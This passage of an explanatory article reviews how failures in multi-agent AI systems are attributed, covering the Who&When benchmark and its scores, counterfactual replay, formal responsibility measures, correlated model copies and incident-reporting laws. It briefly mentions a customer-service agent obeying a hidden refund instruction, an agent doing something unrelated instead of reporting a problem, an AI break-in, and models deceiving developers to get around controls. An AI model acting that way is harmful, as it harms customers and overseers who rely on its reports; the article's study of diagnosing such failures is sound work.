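A run may also contain several errors that are each enough to make it fail, so correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. Because AI models choose their words partly at random, the same team may make a different mistake, or none, on a second run.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first standard test, Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. A program assembled 126 of these teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other team, Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps.

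The task is to name the agent and the step of the "decisive error". Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

This definition applies the but-for test to single steps, with the generous assumption that everything after the corrected step also goes right. Suppose one agent misreads a file at step 3, and another would have gotten the calculation at step 8 wrong whatever the file contained. Under this definition, step 3 is to blame, although correcting it alone would not have prevented the failure.

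Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs and judging which correction would have worked. Nobody tested these judgments by rerunning the systems with the corrections made. The work took the experts 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, search the logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picking the half of the remaining log that contained the error. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o matched the experts, averaged over tests in which it was and wasn't told the right answer to the agents' question.

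| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

The study's best-known results come from different methods. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that caused a failure, and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Finding the step that caused it worked best when the method went through the log step by step, but this was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On short logs, even the best method for finding the step barely beat guessing.

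The methods did better in aggregate. Across all of Magentic-One's logs, each method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. Hundreds of unreliable judgments can therefore help a developer decide which agent to improve, but an investigator with a single incident can't average out the errors in this way.

### Higher scores in 2026

Scores have since risen considerably. Deng and colleagues had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step forwards and backwards. Across all 184 logs, this method found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 52.7 per cent.

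Newer models also do better, even without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed them the logs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the long logs and the right step in 35.7 per cent. The test set had only 28 long logs, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points. The gap between the agent and step scores matters to anyone using such a verdict, because a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

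Some of the highest scores come from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the location of the error is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time.

But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent playing a text-based game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Small models trained on the labels scored almost as well or better, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu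 and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without such training lost at most nine points. Deng and colleagues used general-purpose models, so this shortcut probably explains less of their score.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a crude rule, always naming the last step as the source of the failure, was right 96 per cent of the time on one set of retail tasks, better than every trained method in the comparison.

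This possibility also complicates Zheng and colleagues' most interesting finding. They trained simple classifiers on small models' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. That may be right, but a classifier trained on labels can also learn how faulty steps tend to be worded, which is different from learning why a run failed.

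Accuracy is much lower when a failure has more than one labelled cause. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on 50 logs from telecommunications work in which a user had complained about the result. The method found 36 per cent of the steps that people had labelled as causes, and only 20 per cent of the steps it named were correct. On the short Who&When logs, which have one labelled error each, it was right 44.4 per cent of the time.

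Real logs can also be far longer than any in Who&When. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Models tended to settle on an early plausible explanation and leave much of the record unread. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for new evidence raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. The two instructions worked equally well with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On short logs, the extra rounds often led models to abandon a correct answer.

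### One failure, several culprits

Some of the models' apparent mistakes are disagreements with doubtful labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the long Who&When failures and thought the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the question, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents had gone wrong together. For example, a supervising agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the label 53 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 7 per cent in the uncertain ones.

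In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had contributed to a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 per cent were marked by all three and 56 per cent by only one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will consider an attempt to write code an error, while another will consider it reasonable.

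Experts who agree on all the facts can still blame different agents if they follow different rules. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the research agent is responsible because its error came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the checking agent, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. Under *LongRCA Bench* (2026), if an instruction already contains the error, the cause is the step that gave the instruction, not the step that carried it out.

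All of these rules are defensible. A developer who wants to prevent the error needs to know where it began, and one who wants to catch the next error needs to know which check failed. But a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a good answer to the other question as wrong. According to In and colleagues, models should offer several explanations with reasons for each. That seems sensible for debugging, but a court or regulator would still have to decide which explanation bears on who was at fault.

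### Running the failure again

An investigator can test a suspected cause by counterfactual replay, which means returning the system to the moment before a step, changing that step, and letting the agents continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated online shop for this purpose. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the shop and the agent's record to the moment before the chosen step.
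2. Replace the agent's action with one that a diagnosing model proposes.
3. Let the original agent finish the task, five times over.
4. Do the same with the agent's original action, and subtract.

The success rate with the old action is subtracted because an agent may succeed on a second try even without the repair. If it succeeds in four out of five runs with the new action and one out of five with the old one, the repair raises the success rate by 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

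The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, though its lead over the others was too small to be statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent rarely recovered from on its own, so the results provide little evidence about failures that depend on luck.

Repairing a run by changing a step doesn't prove that the step caused the failure. If an agent reads an outdated refund policy early in a run, someone can still fix the result by entering the correct refund at the end. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same run. When they edited a suspect instruction or plan and ran Magentic-One again, 18 to 28 per cent of the failed runs succeeded. Their tests confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided.

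Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models running on a provider's shared computers can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. One rerun therefore proves little, and an investigator has to compare how often each version fails over many reruns.

Redoing an early step also means redoing everything after it, so an irrelevant step can seem important. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message containing a hidden order to issue a refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. Redoing the look-up may prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the result. Here that step is the decision, because the agent has already decided by the time it issues the refund.

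Testing one step at a time misleads when two errors cause a failure only in combination. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible, with an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds to the risk of failure over every order in which the steps could be considered. Two equal errors then get half each. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples. In one with a known total effect of 0.91, it gave the two errors 0.44 and 0.45.

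A replay is also worthless if it does not restore the exact state of the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each from a copy that seemed perfect. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, nine of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and when they failed 20 per cent of the time, 20 differed. The copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position made all 24 match.

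Comparing the copies with one another or checking the final results would not have revealed the problem, because the copies all agreed and the results were the same every time. The experiment shows that a restored copy needs checking against the original run. It involved no AI model, so it doesn't measure how often such a fault would mislead an investigator.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also separate what an agent remembers from the state of the world around it. If an investigator deletes a mistaken refund from the agent's record but leaves the money in the customer's account, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. The investigator may need to change only the record to test what the agent had read, but must change both the record and the account to test the whole mistake.

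These requirements are manageable in a simulated shop. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects, such as sending an email, and it would be unreasonable to ask Hugging Face to let the same agents back into its servers. Replay may also help only a little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, letting a model rerun parts of a failure raised its accuracy in finding the step that caused it only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

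### Degrees of responsibility

Changing one action at a time can't settle cases of overdetermination. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of "actual cause," proposed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, that handles such cases. The investigator writes equations for how each factor in the event depends on others. Roughly, an act is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would depend on the act under some permitted change to the other factors. The definition limits these changes because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

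Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

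The same calculation works for a market. Suppose ten traders hold equal amounts of stock, and the market breaks if at least six sell. All ten sell, so removing any one changes nothing. But if four had held back, any one of the remaining six could have prevented the break by holding back too. So k is 4 and each trader's responsibility is 1/5.

| Traders who sell | k | Responsibility of each seller |
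|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 |

The results for ten sellers add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. The Shapley value would give each seller one-tenth. Shapley values divide up a total, while Chockler and Halpern's measure shows how close each act came to being decisive, so the right choice depends on which of these the investigator wants to know.

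The table also shows that each seller's responsibility falls as more sellers join in, although each has done the same thing. If any ten agents could have carried out an attack and 700 took part, each would have a responsibility of 1/691. This fairly describes how little each agent mattered to the outcome, but it would be a poor excuse for taking part.

The measure does not account for what the sellers knew. Chockler and Halpern handle this separately with a degree of blame, which is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they believed. Suppose a trader thinks it equally likely that five or nine others will sell. The trader's responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, so the degree of blame is (1 + 1/5)/2, or 0.6. If the trader was certain that only two others would sell, the degree of blame is zero, because three sales could not have broken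 the market.

That zero may be too low if the trader could easily have found out what the others were planning. The formula leaves out whether someone had a duty to check, what they intended, and whether the act was lawful. Halpern's review partly accounts for such standards by giving more weight to changes that would make events more normal. If one agent follows its instructions and another breaks into a server, it is more natural to imagine the break-in not happening. But someone still has to decide what counts as normal, and there may be no settled practice for new kinds of AI agent.

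### Copies of one model

The market example assumes that each trader could have acted differently while the others stayed the same, which is doubtful if they all rely on one AI model. Suppose each of ten trading agents sells on 30 per cent of bad days. If they decide independently, six or more will sell together on about 5 per cent of bad days. If they are copies of one model that always reach the same decision, all ten will sell together on 30 per cent of bad days. Any single agent's records would look the same in both cases, so an investigator who studied the agents separately would miss the greater risk of their selling together.

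The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations as one of the risks of AI in a November 2024 report. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress. Both described a possibility rather than a past crash.

A study by In and colleagues measured something similar in models that diagnose failures. Answers from the same model disagreed with each other much less than answers from different models did, so an investigator who asks one model five times gets less than five independent opinions. Combining different models also produced better diagnoses than asking one model repeatedly. The study doesn't show that copies of a model would trade alike.

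When sellers share a model, it can make more sense to assign responsibility to the model than to each copy. If all ten sellers run the same model, changing it could stop all of them, so the model's responsibility is 1, while each copy's is still 1/5. If three models control four, three and three sellers, the market still breaks if any one model is removed, and each model's responsibility is 1/2.

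These figures depend on what the firms would have used instead. A rival model trained on similar data might have sold on the same day, and then changing the model would have made no difference. Researchers could test this in simulated markets, like those with portfolio insurers, by rerunning the same day with a different model. Finding a model responsible in this sense does not settle whether its developer or the firms that chose it should answer for the result.

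### Records and reporting rules

Many logs omit information needed to find the cause of a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote but usually not what the agent was shown, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of its failures could not be reliably attributed for that reason. To measure the effect of this missing information, they collected 220 failures with full records. A model found the step that caused the failure 30 per cent of the time when it could see the agents' inputs and a description of the system, but 17 per cent of the time when it saw only their outputs. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell by a smaller proportion, from 66 to 54 per cent.

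Replay requires more still. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) sets out six things that must be on record before anyone can properly replay an agent's decision:

- the exact version of the model
- everything the agent had to work with, including messages, tool descriptions and memory
- the random seed and settings, or a known limit on how much reruns vary
- what any monitoring system could see
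- the agent's permissions and the rules in force at the time
- enough detail about tools and their effects to rebuild the surroundings

Knowing a model's version helps little if nobody can run it any more, as with the main model in the July break-in. The records also have to cover every organisation involved, because an agent's developer may have the record of its reasoning while the victim has the server logs. Stocks and futures have a similar problem, since no single audit trail covers both.

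Incident-reporting laws have so far focused on getting reports to the authorities quickly. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

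California's definition includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody could therefore fall outside that part of the law, though another part covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law specifies the records needed for a replay, so a developer could report an incident on time and still be unable to reconstruct it.
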